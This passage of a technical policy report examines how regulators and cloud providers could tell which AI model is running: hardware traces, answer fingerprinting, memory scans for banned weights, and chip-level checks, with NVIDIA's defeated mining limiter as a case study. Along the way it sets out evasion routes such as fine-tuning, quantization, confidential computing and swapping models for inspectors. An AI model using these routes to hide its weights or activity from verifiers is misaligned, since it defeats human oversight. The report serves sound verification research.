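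Motta's classifier became less accurate as the models became more alike. It separated two types of image model, DenseNet and MobileNet, with an F1 score of 0.93, but scored only 0.63 on three versions of DenseNet that differ mainly in their number of layers. Motta also tried to estimate the number of layers directly. For a version with 120 convolutional layers, the average estimates ranged from about 80 to 107, and the closest came from training, not inference. Such estimates could not distinguish models with the same number of layers and the same widths.

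Even a perfect architecture detector raises false alarms when permitted models have the same shape as a banned one. Suppose a provider hosts 10,000 inference jobs, of which ten run a banned model and 200 run permitted models of the same shape. The detector flags all 210, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are correct. Watching for longer doesn't help, because all the flagged jobs have the banned model's shape.

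Architecture is better for ruling models out than for confirming which one is running. If an operator declares one model and the trace fits a much larger one, the declaration is probably false. But a trace that fits the declaration could also come from a different model of the same shape. Architecture checks are therefore most useful against crude substitutions, and they give little protection against an operator who fine-tunes a permitted model or trains a new one with the same architecture.

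A verifier can't close this gap by measuring the same signals more precisely. According to an overview on the blog Computer Architecture Today, side channels have revealed model architectures, but none can recover the weights of large language models at scale. The overview suggests that attackers aim for coarser properties, such as how many weights are zero or how many bits store each one. Those properties might distinguish some copies, but an ordinary fine-tuned model can have the same precision as the original, and both can have almost no zeros. If the verifier can read GPU memory, comparing the weights is a more direct test.

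Conversely, one model can produce many different traces. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data the GPU reads for each token. Serving many users together increases the arithmetic for each pass through the weights, and in a mixture-of-experts model it also activates more of the experts. Serving programs differ in how they divide the same mathematics into GPU operations, sometimes combining several steps into one.

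Xiao and colleagues' system identified layers with 97.1% accuracy when it was trained and tested on models running in PyTorch. Accuracy fell to 66.9% when they tested the PyTorch-trained system on models running in TensorFlow, another framework. Changing the GPU had a similar effect, with an average accuracy of 70.5% across chip generations. Training on both frameworks brought accuracy back to 95% or more, so a verifier can solve the software problem if it has examples of every common setup.

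Collecting those examples could be a lot of work. With four serving programs, three levels of precision, five types of GPU and three levels of load, a verifier would need 180 sets of recordings for each model. New versions of the software could make some of the recordings outdated.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A model's answers depend on the values of its weights, so the answers can distinguish copies that hardware traces can't. The verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to the suspect service and compares the answers with those of known models, which requires no access to the hardware.

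The comparison has to allow for rounding differences between types of GPU. Rounding also differs between serving programs, because they add the same numbers in different orders. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct result is exactly 1, but an NVIDIA A100 computes 0.99999994 and an H100 computes 0.99999905.

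Such errors can accumulate until they change an answer. The researchers asked the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. It gave "No" a probability of 62% on one combination of chip and software, and "Yes" a probability of 56% on another. A verifier who treated a single changed answer as proof of a different model would accuse honest operators.

Wimbauer and colleagues used these differences to identify the serving program, attention software and GPU type running a model. They ran each of three small models on 30 combinations of these components. When the model always chose its most probable next token (temperature zero), their classifiers identified all three components correctly every time, and 113 prompts were enough. With random sampling, as in most chatbots, average accuracy was 76–80% for the serving program but fell as low as 46% for the attention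 software and 58% for the GPU.

These figures are for identifying the system that runs a known model, not the model itself. Wimbauer and colleagues assume that an attacker already knows the model's name, and cite earlier fingerprinting methods for learning it. Their work is still useful to a verifier. It could expose an operator who declares one type of chip and uses another, and it shows how much variation the verifier should expect from a single model before concluding that it is a different one.

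A copy fine-tuned for one narrow task can be hard to tell from the original even here, because it may give nearly the same answers to everything outside that task. The prompts therefore have to touch on whatever changed. A system prompt, the standing instructions an operator places before each conversation, can also change the answers without changing the weights.

The larger limitation is that the verifier needs to be able to query the model. A verifier can pose as an ordinary customer of a public chatbot, and the company may have no easy way to recognise the test. But if someone secretly runs a banned model for private use, the verifier has no way to send it prompts. An operator under inspection can also answer the verifier's prompts with a permitted model while the banned one serves other users. To prevent that, the verifier has to choose samples from the real traffic and run them again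 on trusted hardware.

### Models missing from the list

Most of the classifiers described above choose from a fixed list of models, and they return a name from that list even when the running model isn't on it. Motta acknowledges that TEXAS would probably misclassify a new type of workload instead of flagging it as unknown.

This is a serious weakness for enforcement, because the models of greatest concern may be secret. A developer that trains a model in violation of a treaty won't give inspectors a copy to record. If the classifier has been trained to recognize only 20 permitted models, it will label the secret model as whichever of those it most resembles, and the verifier will see nothing wrong.

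One remedy is to reconstruct the architecture instead of matching it to a list of known models. Xiao and colleagues do this by dividing the signal into layers, identifying each layer's type and estimating its dimensions. Their system can describe a model that was not in its training data, provided that the data included the same kinds of layer, but it works less well on unconventional layers. Wave's solver also depends less on such a list, because it tests whether the counter readings are consistent with a claimed size.

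Another approach is a signature check that flags whatever departs from a record of permitted work. Kimpson built one without using any examples of prohibited work. This approach fits a whitelist well, because the verifier only needs to know that an unfamiliar model isn't on the list, without identifying it.

The drawback is more false alarms, because an approved model would look unfamiliar after a software update or on a new type of chip until the verifier recorded it again. A signature check catches unknown architectures, but it would pass an unapproved model that has different weights in the same architecture as an approved one.

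### Chatbot or agent

A verifier may know which model is running but not what it is being used for. The same weights can answer a person's questions or work through a long task alone, and rules on autonomy treat these uses differently.

An agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's requests, such as searching the web or running code. The program adds each result to the text so far and sends it all back to the model for the next step. GPU activity should therefore come in bursts, with pauses while the program carries out each request. The context, meaning all the text that the model takes into account, also grows with every step.

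Suppose an agent starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and makes 40 calls to the model, with 2,000 tokens added between one call and the next. The last call has a context of 83,000 tokens. If the server processed the whole context on every call, it would process about 1.76 million tokens in total. Serving programs can avoid this by caching the intermediate results and processing each of the 83,000 tokens only once. The prefill phase of each call then looks much like that of a short question.

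The decode phase reveals more because the GPU rereads the cache for every token it produces. In a model laid out like Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token of context at 16 bits, or 27 GB by the last call. With the weights stored at 8 bits on a single H200, the maximum speed would fall from 67 tokens per second at the start of the task to 49 at the end.

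A verifier could measure a change of that size if the GPU served only one conversation. But a chatbot user who pastes in a long report causes the same slowdown, and one who keeps adding documents causes it gradually. Commercial servers also handle many conversations at once. While one agent waits for a tool, the GPU works on other people's requests, and its power and memory readings show only the total.

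None of the fingerprinting studies above ran the same model both as a chatbot and as an agent, so they provide no detection rate for this distinction. The closest measurement comes from another experiment in PAGE404, in which Nazaraliyev and colleagues used the time when a model finished its work to estimate how many tokens it had processed. For 20 short prompts to Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, the average error was 4.6 tokens. In principle, a verifier could use a series of such estimates to find calls that follow one another quickly and keep getting longer. However, the experiment handled one request at a time, with answers of at most 128 tokens, and it relied on detecting when the program shut down. A server that runs continuously doesn't shut down after each answer.

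Power measurements might show similar patterns. Jiang, Garrigus and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration of LLM Workload Reliability based on di/dt Effects and Voltage Droops*, found that the regular structure of language-model inference causes large swings in a GPU's power draw. They studied whether those swings make chips unreliable. Using the swings for enforcement would require showing that agent use changes them recognisably on a busy server, and that chatbots with search or long documents don't change them in the same way.

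The server's records are more promising than the chip's. The company that runs the model can see which requests belong together, how much of the cache each one reuses and how soon it follows the previous answer. If forty requests extend the same context and each arrives within a second or two of the previous answer, they almost certainly come from a program, because a person needs time to read and type. A job that translates thousands of separate documents would also send requests quickly, but those requests would share little context.

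Such a pattern is evidence of automation, but autonomy in Aguirre's sense also depends on the amount of human oversight. The GPU does the same work whether a programmer approves each change to a piece of code or a program approves every change automatically. The pauses don't reveal whether a person is overseeing the work either, since a long one may mean that someone is checking it or that a test is taking ten minutes to run.

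Cutting a GPU server off from the internet wouldn't necessarily prevent agent use, because the program that calls the tools often runs elsewhere, such as on a customer's laptop, and only exchanges text with the server. To distinguish an agent from a chatbot, a verifier would need to read that text, where tool descriptions and requests to use tools usually appear, and know whether a person approved the actions. A company that serves the model to customers can read the text unless confidential computing prevents it, but the approvals may happen entirely on the customer's side. An operator that runs its own agents holds the only records of both the text and the approvals.

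## Searching memory for a banned model

A verifier can identify a running model by reading its weights from memory and comparing them with a known copy. Because fine-tuning changes the weights, this method can distinguish a model from its fine-tuned versions, which hardware traces can't do. It is suited to catching someone who runs a banned model that is already trained, but it is much less useful against hidden training, because the weights keep changing. Google already does something similar to find programs that mine cryptocurrency.

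### How Google finds cryptocurrency miners

Intruders who break into a cloud account often use its machines to mine cryptocurrency and leave the owner with the bill. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cited a Google report that found intruders had mined on 86% of compromised cloud machines. The post announced Virtual Machine Threat Detection, which looks for miners from outside the customer's machine.

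The service is part of the hypervisor. According to Google Cloud's documentation, it scans each virtual machine's memory just after the customer creates the machine and every 30 minutes after that, without pausing the machine. The service needs no program inside the machine, so malware there has little chance to switch the service off or feed it false data.

At first the hypervisor can read only blocks of bytes, so the service has to work out which program they belong to. It gathers the names of running programs, the processor time each one uses, readings from the processor's performance counters and information about the machine code. It then runs two tests on the contents of memory.

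One test uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a different one. The service hashes pages, the small blocks (usually 4 KB) into which an operating system divides memory, and compares the results with hashes from known miners.

The other test uses pattern rules, written in a format called YARA, that describe byte sequences typical of miners. Some rules match fixed numbers that a mining algorithm needs. Rewriting a miner changes its hashes, but the new version usually still needs those numbers.

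When either test finds a match, the service reports it to the customer and names the program responsible if it can, but doesn't stop that program. Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, customers are responsible for responding to attacks, but Google will give up to $1 million a year in credits for costs from attacks it failed to report. Google's protection doesn't cover mining that customers start themselves, although its terms of service forbid such mining.

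Google turns the scans on automatically for organisations that buy the premium tier of its security product, but customers can turn them off. The service therefore protects customers from intruders rather than policing the customers. To enforce a ban, a provider would have to make the scans compulsory and receive the results itself. The hypervisor could read memory as it does now, so the changes would mostly be to contracts and law.

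### Reading GPU memory from outside

Searching for weights would take more than a new contract, because the weights are mostly in GPU memory. Google's documentation mentions the virtual machine's ordinary memory and its main processor's counters, but not the memory of an attached GPU.

Ordinary memory can still hold useful evidence. Linux usually keeps recently read files in spare memory, in pages that line up with the file, so a published weights file may leave pages that match the original exactly. These can remain until the machine needs the space. But a server that streams its weights directly to the GPU may leave no such copy. Pattern rules are little help, because a rule that recognises the code of vLLM or another serving program would also match when that program runs permitted models. Weights also lack fixed numbers that a rule could search for, as it can with a cryptocurrency miner,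 because small changes to all the weights can leave the model's answers nearly the same.

NVIDIA sells a tool that comes closer to identifying models. The *DOCA Argus Service Guide* says the tool runs on a BlueField, a separate processor card, and reads the memory of the server that holds the card. It reports which programs are running, the files they open, the commands that started them and the GPUs they use. It also reports the hash of each container image, the package in which a customer installs software. Another system can look up those hashes in software repositories to help identify AI models and agents.

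This works if the weights are inside the package. Many customers install a standard serving package and download the weights separately, so the hash is the same whichever model they run. The command that started the server may include the model's name, but the tenant can change that name. Argus collects the GPU's make, model, serial number and usage readings, but not the contents of its memory.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rules out inspection. It says its operators cannot access a customer's virtual machine or the data a customer sends to a GPU, and its service terms include this restriction. The protection covers several series of GPU servers, including the P4 and P5 (AWSInsider, 2024). Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, says that no "system or person" can access the memory of these machines, which would exclude automatic scanners as well as employees. The security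 firm NCC Group reviewed the design in 2023 and supported AWS's claims. To search for banned models, AWS would have to change both its design and its contracts.

None of the three companies documents a way to read a tenant's GPU memory from outside. The hardware is less of an obstacle, because an H100 blocks the hypervisor from reading its memory only when confidential computing is on.

Security researchers have read GPU memory without the owner's cooperation. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes an earlier attack called TunnelS, which copies GPU memory over the connection between the GPU and the rest of the machine. That connection is mostly idle during inference, so the attack doesn't interrupt the model. A provider that controls the host could presumably build an authorised version, though tenants would have good reason to object.

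### Looking for exact copies

Suppose a provider can read GPU memory and wants to find a 140 GB model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. A 4 KB page holds 2,048 weights, so the model fills about 34 million pages. The verifier hashes every page of a reference copy once. At 32 bytes per hash, the list of hashes takes up about 1.1 GB, and the provider can use it to search for the model without having a copy.

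The verifier doesn't need to read all of the memory. If the banned model fills only 1% of it, a random sample of 1,000 pages, or 4 MB, has a better than 99.99% chance of including at least one of the model's pages. False alarms should be very rare, and much rarer than with telemetry, because two independently trained models almost never have the same 2,048 weights in a row. This holds as long as the verifier leaves out common pages, such as blocks of zeros.

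The search finds a banned base model just as easily when someone has adapted it with LoRA and kept the added weights separate, because all 34 million pages of the base model stay intact. An adapter with 200 million weights adds about 98,000 pages, or 0.3%. If only the adapted version is banned, the provider has to look for the adapter's own pages, which requires a copy of the adapter.

Ordinary fine-tuning is harder to handle because it changes the base weights themselves. A page matches only if all 2,048 of its weights are unchanged. If fine-tuning alters one weight in a thousand, evenly spread, about 13% of the pages survive, which is still more than enough to identify the model. If it alters one in a hundred, fewer than one page in the whole model is expected to survive.

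Converting the model to another precision changes nearly every page, and many users do this just to save memory. The provider can add hashes for popular conversions to its list, but anyone can make a new conversion, and different settings produce different weights.

Even unchanged weights may not match the verifier's hashes if the serving program arranges them differently. In a model of width 8,192, some matrices have 16 KB rows. If the program splits those rows over eight GPUs, each GPU receives 2 KB of every row. A 4 KB page then contains pieces of two rows that were not adjacent in the original file. The verifier would need to prepare hashes for each common arrangement.

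The size of the blocks matters too. NVIDIA's driver usually manages GPU memory in 2 MB pages, according to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). Each page holds more than a million 16-bit weights, and changing any one of them changes the page's hash. A verifier should therefore hash smaller blocks within each page.

Exact matching takes little computation and produces strong evidence against people who run a published model unmodified. It works poorly against anyone who has changed the weights, and it can't find a secret model because the verifier has no copy to hash.

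### Looking for a resemblance

A verifier can instead compare the statistics of the weights, which change much less than the hashes do. Lin and colleagues tested a simple version of this on language models doing inference. They had found a hardware flaw that let one program on a workstation GPU read another's memory, and they used it to copy a running model's weights. A provider with authorised access could use the same comparison method without needing the flaw.

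The researchers calculated the average weight in each layer, the spread of the weights and the share that were zero. They then compared these numbers with a reference for each of four model families, using a score that is 1 when two patterns are the same and near 0 when they are unrelated. The 11 models tested, most of them fine-tuned, scored between 0.97 and 1.00 against the reference for their own family. Copying a model of about 16 GB took a minute and a half, and identifying it took about 15 minutes.

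The wrong families did not always score much lower. Mistral's models scored 0.94 against the reference for Llama 2, only slightly below the lowest correct score. A verifier comparing hundreds of families would probably find closer pairs, and the test is too small to estimate a false-positive rate.

The method also can't distinguish between models in the same family. Llama 2 and its chat version both scored 0.99 against the Llama 2 reference. This helps if a ban covers a model and everything derived from it, because the verifier doesn't need a copy of each version, but not if only one version is banned.

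In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) used more informative statistics to compare more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. For their basic measure, they squared all the weights in a matrix, added the squares and took the square root. They did this for every layer, then measured how closely the resulting series of numbers from two models rose and fell together. Models with separate origins scored low, models of different sizes from the same family scored higher, and models that shared a base scored highest. Earlier methods also recognised a shared base, but often confused the other two groups.

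To distinguish versions of the same base model, Chen and colleagues compared the main directions in which each weight matrix stretches its inputs. These directions shifted with the training method and the amount of data used in later training. A verifier might therefore be able to tell a permitted version from a banned one by their weights, even without an exact copy of either. Nobody has tried this on models in GPU memory.

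Changes to the weights can also weaken a statistical match. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compared several kinds of fingerprint on models that had been fine-tuned, pruned (had some of their weights removed) or converted to a lower precision. Two weight-based fingerprints became clearly less similar to the original on some of the fine-tuned models. One of them held up well in most conversions to lower precision but was unstable for OLMo-2-7B. An evader could hide a model's origin by fine-tuning it heavily, but a telemetry detector might catch that training.

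Chen and colleagues started from weight files in which every matrix is labeled, but a verifier searching memory first has to find where each matrix begins and ends. Serving programs normally make this easy. In tests on two language models, Jain and colleagues found that 91–96% of the memory addresses that were consecutive for the program were also consecutive in physical memory. They reassembled up to 11 GB of a model from copies of GPU memory in about eight hours.

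The same researchers built CloakLM, software that defends against this kind of theft by scattering a model's pages around the memory. It reduced the share of neighbouring addresses to below 3% without measurably slowing the model. With CloakLM running, the researchers could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same eight hours. If cloud customers adopt such defences to prevent theft, statistical searches will also become harder.

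The effect on a provider should be limited, though. Moving a page doesn't change its contents, so searches for exact copies still work. CloakLM also isn't meant to stop anyone who can read the page tables, which record where each page went. Lin and colleagues note that NVIDIA GPUs keep these tables in GPU memory, so a provider that could read all of that memory could put the pages back in order.

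### What confidential computing blocks

Everything above requires the verifier to read the memory, and a tenant can prevent that by using confidential computing. AMD and Intel offer versions for the main processor that work on whole virtual machines. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) explains that each confidential machine has its own key, and that the processor encrypts the machine's data when writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back. The hypervisor still starts and stops the machine but can't read the data. Google's service therefore can't scan these machines, and Peacock promised customers that the service would never process their memory.

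GPUs protect memory differently. In confidential mode, an H100 leaves the weights unencrypted in its memory so that it can read them at full speed, but it blocks the host and other GPUs from reading them and encrypts data travelling between the GPU and the main processor. NVIDIA says some newer Blackwell chips also encrypt traffic between the GPU and its external memory. The GPU's confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine, so a tenant who uses it prevents the provider from reading either GPU memory or main memory.

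An inspector with physical access could in theory probe the memory directly. Gu and colleagues say this is technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip, which makes it unsuitable for routine checks.

Software mistakes are a more common weakness. WhatsApp uses AMD's technology and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs to summarise messages without letting its owner, Meta, read them. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, by the security company Trail of Bits, reports 28 problems found before the launch, eight of them serious. One could have let a malicious hypervisor read the protected memory. Meta fixed the serious problems. Any careful operator would do the same, so a verifier can't rely on such flaws to inspect memory.

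### How many models run this way

Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most inference still ran without this protection because it added 10–20% in delay. That leaves most GPU memory open to inspection in principle, but the slowdown has been shrinking. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports the company's own test of a model with 397 billion weights on its B300 servers. Confidential mode reduced output by between 1% and 7.5%, depending on the load, and by about 4% on average. NVIDIA supports the mode on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises it for entire racks of the company's newest system.

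*Unlocking the Future of Data Security* (Bues, 2025) reports that, in a July 2025 survey of 600 IT managers, 18% of their organisations regularly used confidential computing and another 57% were testing it. These figures are probably higher than for businesses in general, because an industry group that promotes the technology paid for the study and everyone surveyed worked with confidential or regulated data. The survey also counted organisations, so it doesn't measure how many AI models run under confidential computing.

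Some large consumer services already depend on it. Besides WhatsApp, the security blog Unmitigated Risk names Apple's Private Cloud Compute and the private chatbot Confer as services that process requests without being able to read them.

An evader only needs to rent a machine that supports confidential computing and accept a loss of a few per cent in speed. A provider that searched all its other machines would catch careless users and those who didn't know about the search, but the best-informed violators would move to confidential machines.

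A government could respond by banning confidential computing for AI, but legitimate users would lose a lot. Hospitals and banks use it to analyse private records on rented machines, and companies use it to run a model at a customer's site without handing over the weights. Services such as WhatsApp would have to drop their AI features or let their operators read people's messages.

A ban on confidential computing could also make dangerous models easier to steal, because it would remove one of the main protections for their weights. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. The top two are for dangerous models that the best-resourced hackers, including states, might try to steal. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) notes that RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at both levels.

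A narrower rule looks better. A government could allow confidential computing on large GPU servers only if the hardware attests which approved model is running. The provider still couldn't read the memory, but it would have less need to because the attestation would identify the model.

### Machines the search doesn't cover

Google's existing service also has limited ability to find miners on Windows, which matters little for AI because most large GPU servers run Linux. Its lack of support for Arm processors is more serious, because NVIDIA's GH200 and its newest rack-sized systems pair their GPUs with Arm chips. Argus supports Arm, so this limit comes from Google's software and not from the method.

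The service also depends on Google's hypervisor, so it can't scan memory in other companies' clouds or on a customer's premises. Google's related service for machines on AWS examines copies of their disks, not their memory.

### Memory contents and telemetry

| | Telemetry | Memory contents |
|---|---|---|
| Can distinguish | AI from other work, and training from inference | One set of weights from another |
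| Needs beforehand | Recordings of permitted and prohibited work | Hashes or statistics of each banned model |
| Could expose | How busy a customer's machines are | Weights, prompts and answers |
| With confidential computing on | Power and heat remain measurable, but the GPU's detailed counters are off | The provider can't read them |

Memory searches and telemetry each cover a weakness in the other. Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry detector did worst against disguised LoRA training, which leaves the base weights intact. A memory search could therefore identify the model that someone was modifying. It could not prove that training was under way, but telemetry could supply evidence of that.

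Telemetry has an advantage over memory scans in timing, because providers can collect it every second. Google scans memory every 30 minutes, which gives it only a one-in-three chance of catching a model that runs for ten minutes. The scan at creation doesn't help, because it usually happens before the weights have loaded. A provider could fix this by reading a few thousand memory pages at random moments, about once a minute, which would add little traffic.

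Privacy is harder to fix because the GPU memory that holds the weights also holds users' conversations in processed form, and a random sample of pages will include some of them. To limit exposure, the provider could have the scanner compare hashes on the spot and keep only the matches. Statistical matching exposes more because it needs the actual numbers from many pages, not just hashes. It would be reasonable to screen machines by telemetry first, then search the suspicious ones for exact copies, and use statistical matching only when there is other evidence against the customer.

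## Checks in the GPU driver and on the chip

A provider that can't read a tenant's GPU memory could put the check in the GPU's driver or the chip itself. NVIDIA has tried this once on a large scale, when it began selling gaming cards in 2021 that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it down. Within 15 months, miners had defeated the limit on most of them.

### What the driver, firmware and silicon can record

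A program has to request GPU memory from the driver, so the driver can record which program made each request, when, and for how much memory. The sizes of the requests may be a clue to a model's architecture. For example, a square weight matrix in a model of width 8,192 takes up 134 MB at 16 bits, so a long series of requests for blocks of that size would suggest a model of that width. The request sizes no longer provide this clue if the program reserves one large block and divides it up itself.

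The driver also loads kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU. It could hash each kernel and look up the hash in a list, much as Google's scanner does with mining programs. Training in a standard framework uses kernels for the backward pass and the weight update that inference doesn't need, so such a list could help find hidden training. It would be much less useful for finding a banned model, because a serving program such as vLLM can run many models with the same kernels.

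The timing of individual kernels is harder to record. A model with 80 layers and ten kernels in each runs 800 kernels per token, and serving programs often bundle the whole sequence into a single launch to save time. Programs also send much of the work straight to the GPU's queue, bypassing the operating system's part of the driver. A profiling tool can measure every kernel, but it slows the work too much for constant use.

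The driver could hash the weights as it copies them to the GPU, before confidential computing encrypts them for transfer. This would detect only exact copies, but it could cover workloads that the provider cannot inspect. In these cases, though, the driver runs inside the tenant's virtual machine, so the tenant could replace it with one that reports nothing.

Firmware is harder to replace than the driver because the chip can check the manufacturer's signature before running it. It runs on small processors inside the GPU, where it manages clock speeds, power and memory, and it can enforce a rule directly, for instance by lowering the clock speed. The chip's circuits can count operations and hold secret keys that no software can read. But a manufacturer can't add circuits to a finished chip, so any check that needs new ones will spread only as fast as customers replace their hardware.

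### The Lite Hash Rate limiter

In early 2021, people were buying up gaming graphics cards to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining then meant searching by trial and error for numbers that met a mathematical condition. Each attempt required calculating a hash, so a card's earnings depended on its hash rate, the number of hashes it calculated per second.

That February, NVIDIA announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the driver for its new RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. The company said it wanted the cards to reach gamers, but it also had a product to sell to miners, a separate line of mining processors introduced in the same announcement.

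The limiter worked for less than a month. In March NVIDIA gave developers a test driver that lacked part of the limiter's code, which let the RTX 3060 mine at full speed again in some configurations. The card accepted only drivers signed by NVIDIA, but this one was signed and had no expiry date, as Smith explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (2021). NVIDIA withdrew the driver but couldn't recall the copies people already had.

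NVIDIA reissued the limiter for cards shipping from mid-May 2021. These cards would not work with any driver older than a version released in April. In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), Smith suggests that NVIDIA had probably burned tiny fuses in the new chips. The fuses would make a chip reject old firmware, and the new firmware would reject old drivers. Cards already sold could still use the faulty driver. The new cards had the same name as the old ones, so buyers couldn't tell them apart.

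The company extended the limiter, by then called Lite Hash Rate, to other cards in the series. By August 2021 mining software could reach about 70% of the cards' full speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on nearly all of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* reported a test in which one card rose from 77 million hashes per second to about 110 million. Another card, with a newer version of the limiter, stayed at about 65 million.

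NVIDIA dropped the limiter in October 2022, a month after Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* describes a test of the new driver on a closely related currency, where the hash rate rose from 75 million to 103 million hashes per second. The old driver had therefore still been slowing down people whose software didn't defeat it. A similar check on AI chips might stop careless users long after determined ones had found a way around it.

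Miners went to this trouble for modest sums. Smith estimated that an unrestricted RTX 3060 earned around $5 a day in March 2021. An H100 earns that much in an hour at the rental price in Heim and Egan's 2023 estimate, so the incentive to defeat a limit on AI chips would be far greater.

### Why AI models are harder to single out

Ethereum mining used one fixed algorithm, and the network rejected results produced any other way. Each hash needed 64 reads of 128 bytes from scattered places in a table of more than 4 GB. At 103 million hashes per second, these reads total about 840 GB per second, over 90% of the memory bandwidth of the card PC Gamer tested. Few games read memory this way. NVIDIA also looked for outward signs of a mining machine, such as a card with no monitor attached.

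The limiter affected only this algorithm and its close relatives. Miners could still produce some other currencies at full speed, according to PC Gamer.

A banned AI model uses the same matrix multiplications as permitted models, so a check can't identify it by its algorithm, and slowing those operations would slow every model on the chip. Developers can also change their algorithms whenever they like, whereas Ethereum miners all had to follow the network's rules. A missing monitor doesn't help identify a banned model either, because data-centre GPUs don't have monitors attached.

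A driver check modelled on Lite Hash Rate could therefore help enforce a rule against running AI on gaming cards, or perhaps against training on certain chips. It couldn't enforce a ban on a particular model unless it also compared the weights with that model's.

### Making a check harder to remove

Owners could get around the mining limiter because they controlled the computer that held the card. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are checks built into a chip or its firmware so that the owner can't easily remove them. Rahman and Tajdari's detector of hidden training depends on such a mechanism when the operator is suspected, because software alone can't guarantee that the readings are genuine.

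Tamper-resistant counters would protect readings taken inside the chip. Circuits there count operations and memory traffic, and a designer could make it impossible for software to reset the counts. Power readings are harder to protect because the sensors are usually on the surrounding circuit board, where the owner can reach them.

The readings also have to reach the verifier unchanged. In signed telemetry, the verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number and its current readings with a key that never leaves the chip. An operator can't replay old readings because they would contain the wrong number. Sending nine four-byte readings and a 64-byte signature every second would produce about 9 MB per chip per day, so data volume isn't an obstacle. The signature proves which chip produced the readings, but they can still be wrong if someone has tampered with a sensor.

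Secure boot protects the monitoring program from tampering. When the chip starts, its circuits check the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next, so an altered monitor would never run. However, the chip will accept anything its manufacturer signs, including a mistake, as happened with the RTX 3060. A safer design would give each signed version an expiry date and have the chip record the oldest version it may accept. This design would still depend on the manufacturer's signing key, and anyone who stole the key could sign a monitor that every chip would accept.

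A stricter design would make the chip stop working without a current licence. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by Petrie to enforce export controls this way, using firmware on chips that need no network connection. In a typical version, a regulator signs a licence that allows one chip a set amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations, and stops or slows down when the allowance runs out.

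Such a licence would be better at limiting large training runs than at stopping a banned model. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 10^21 FLOP in a month. If a monthly licence allowed that much, a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP would use about 1,000 licences, enough for a regulator to notice. But a large inference service would need just as many, and the regulator couldn't tell from the count whether they were used for training or inference. A single licence would let someone with a finished model of 70 billion weights generate about 7 billion tokens.

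Chips could instead run only workloads that an approved party had signed. Smith compares the RTX 3060's protections to those of game consoles, which normally run only signed software. This restriction is difficult to apply to AI because a signed matrix-multiplication kernel works with any weights. To enforce a whitelist, the signature would also have to cover the weights, and the chip would have to verify them as they loaded. Verifying a 140 GB model at an assumed 10 GB per second would take 14 seconds, which is tolerable for a server that then runs for days.

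The larger drawback would be lost flexibility. A model's weights and ordinary data are both arrays of numbers, and the chip can't distinguish them, so it would have to block any program that could treat one as the other. Researchers couldn't write their own code for such a chip, and businesses couldn't fine-tune a model without getting the result signed. The chip might suit a server that offers a few approved models to the public, but it would be a poor replacement for a general-purpose GPU.

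Hardware can also slow down a category of work. US export rules restricted chips with faster links, so NVIDIA designed the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with links between chips less than half as fast. Large training runs depend on those links, but DeepSeek still trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times the draft treaty's limit. The slower links made training less efficient but did not prevent it, and they do little to stop inference on a model that fits on one chip.

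Rahman and Tajdari also cite a 2026 proposal for hardware that limits the performance of chosen applications, and suggest combining it with their detector so that chips enforce the rules automatically. False alarms would then do more harm. If errors were independent, their false-positive rate of about 3% would mean that a permitted simulation on 100 GPUs had a 96% chance of at least one chip being slowed by mistake in any given half-minute, and the other chips would often have to wait. An automatic limit would therefore need a much lower error rate than a detector that only alerts a human reviewer.

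| Mechanism | Status for AI chips | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot of the manufacturer's firmware | Exists | Keep the protection they were made with |
| Secure boot of a workload monitor | Proposal, using parts that exist | Possible by firmware update on some, if owners install it |
| Tamper-resistant counters | Proposal; ordinary counters exist | Full protection needs new chips |
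| Signed telemetry | Exists for checks of firmware; proposal for workload readings | An update might add it to chips that already hold a signing key |
| Licence to operate | Proposal | Possible by firmware update on some, if owners install it |
| Signed workloads only | Proposal; exists in game consoles | Would probably need new chips |
| Slowing chosen applications | Exists for whole categories, as in the H800; proposal for finer control | Physical limits can't be added |

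Even where an update could add a mechanism, owners have little reason to install an update that restricts them. A government could require the update by law or make it a condition of technical support, but the government would still need to find the chips. An operator who wanted to break the rules could keep the old firmware and disconnect the machines from the internet.

### What Fleet Intelligence collects

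NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a monitoring system already running on large numbers of AI chips. It began as a maintenance tool for data centres. Its software agent reports power, temperature, utilisation, memory use, errors, the condition of the links between GPUs, and the driver and operating system versions on each machine.

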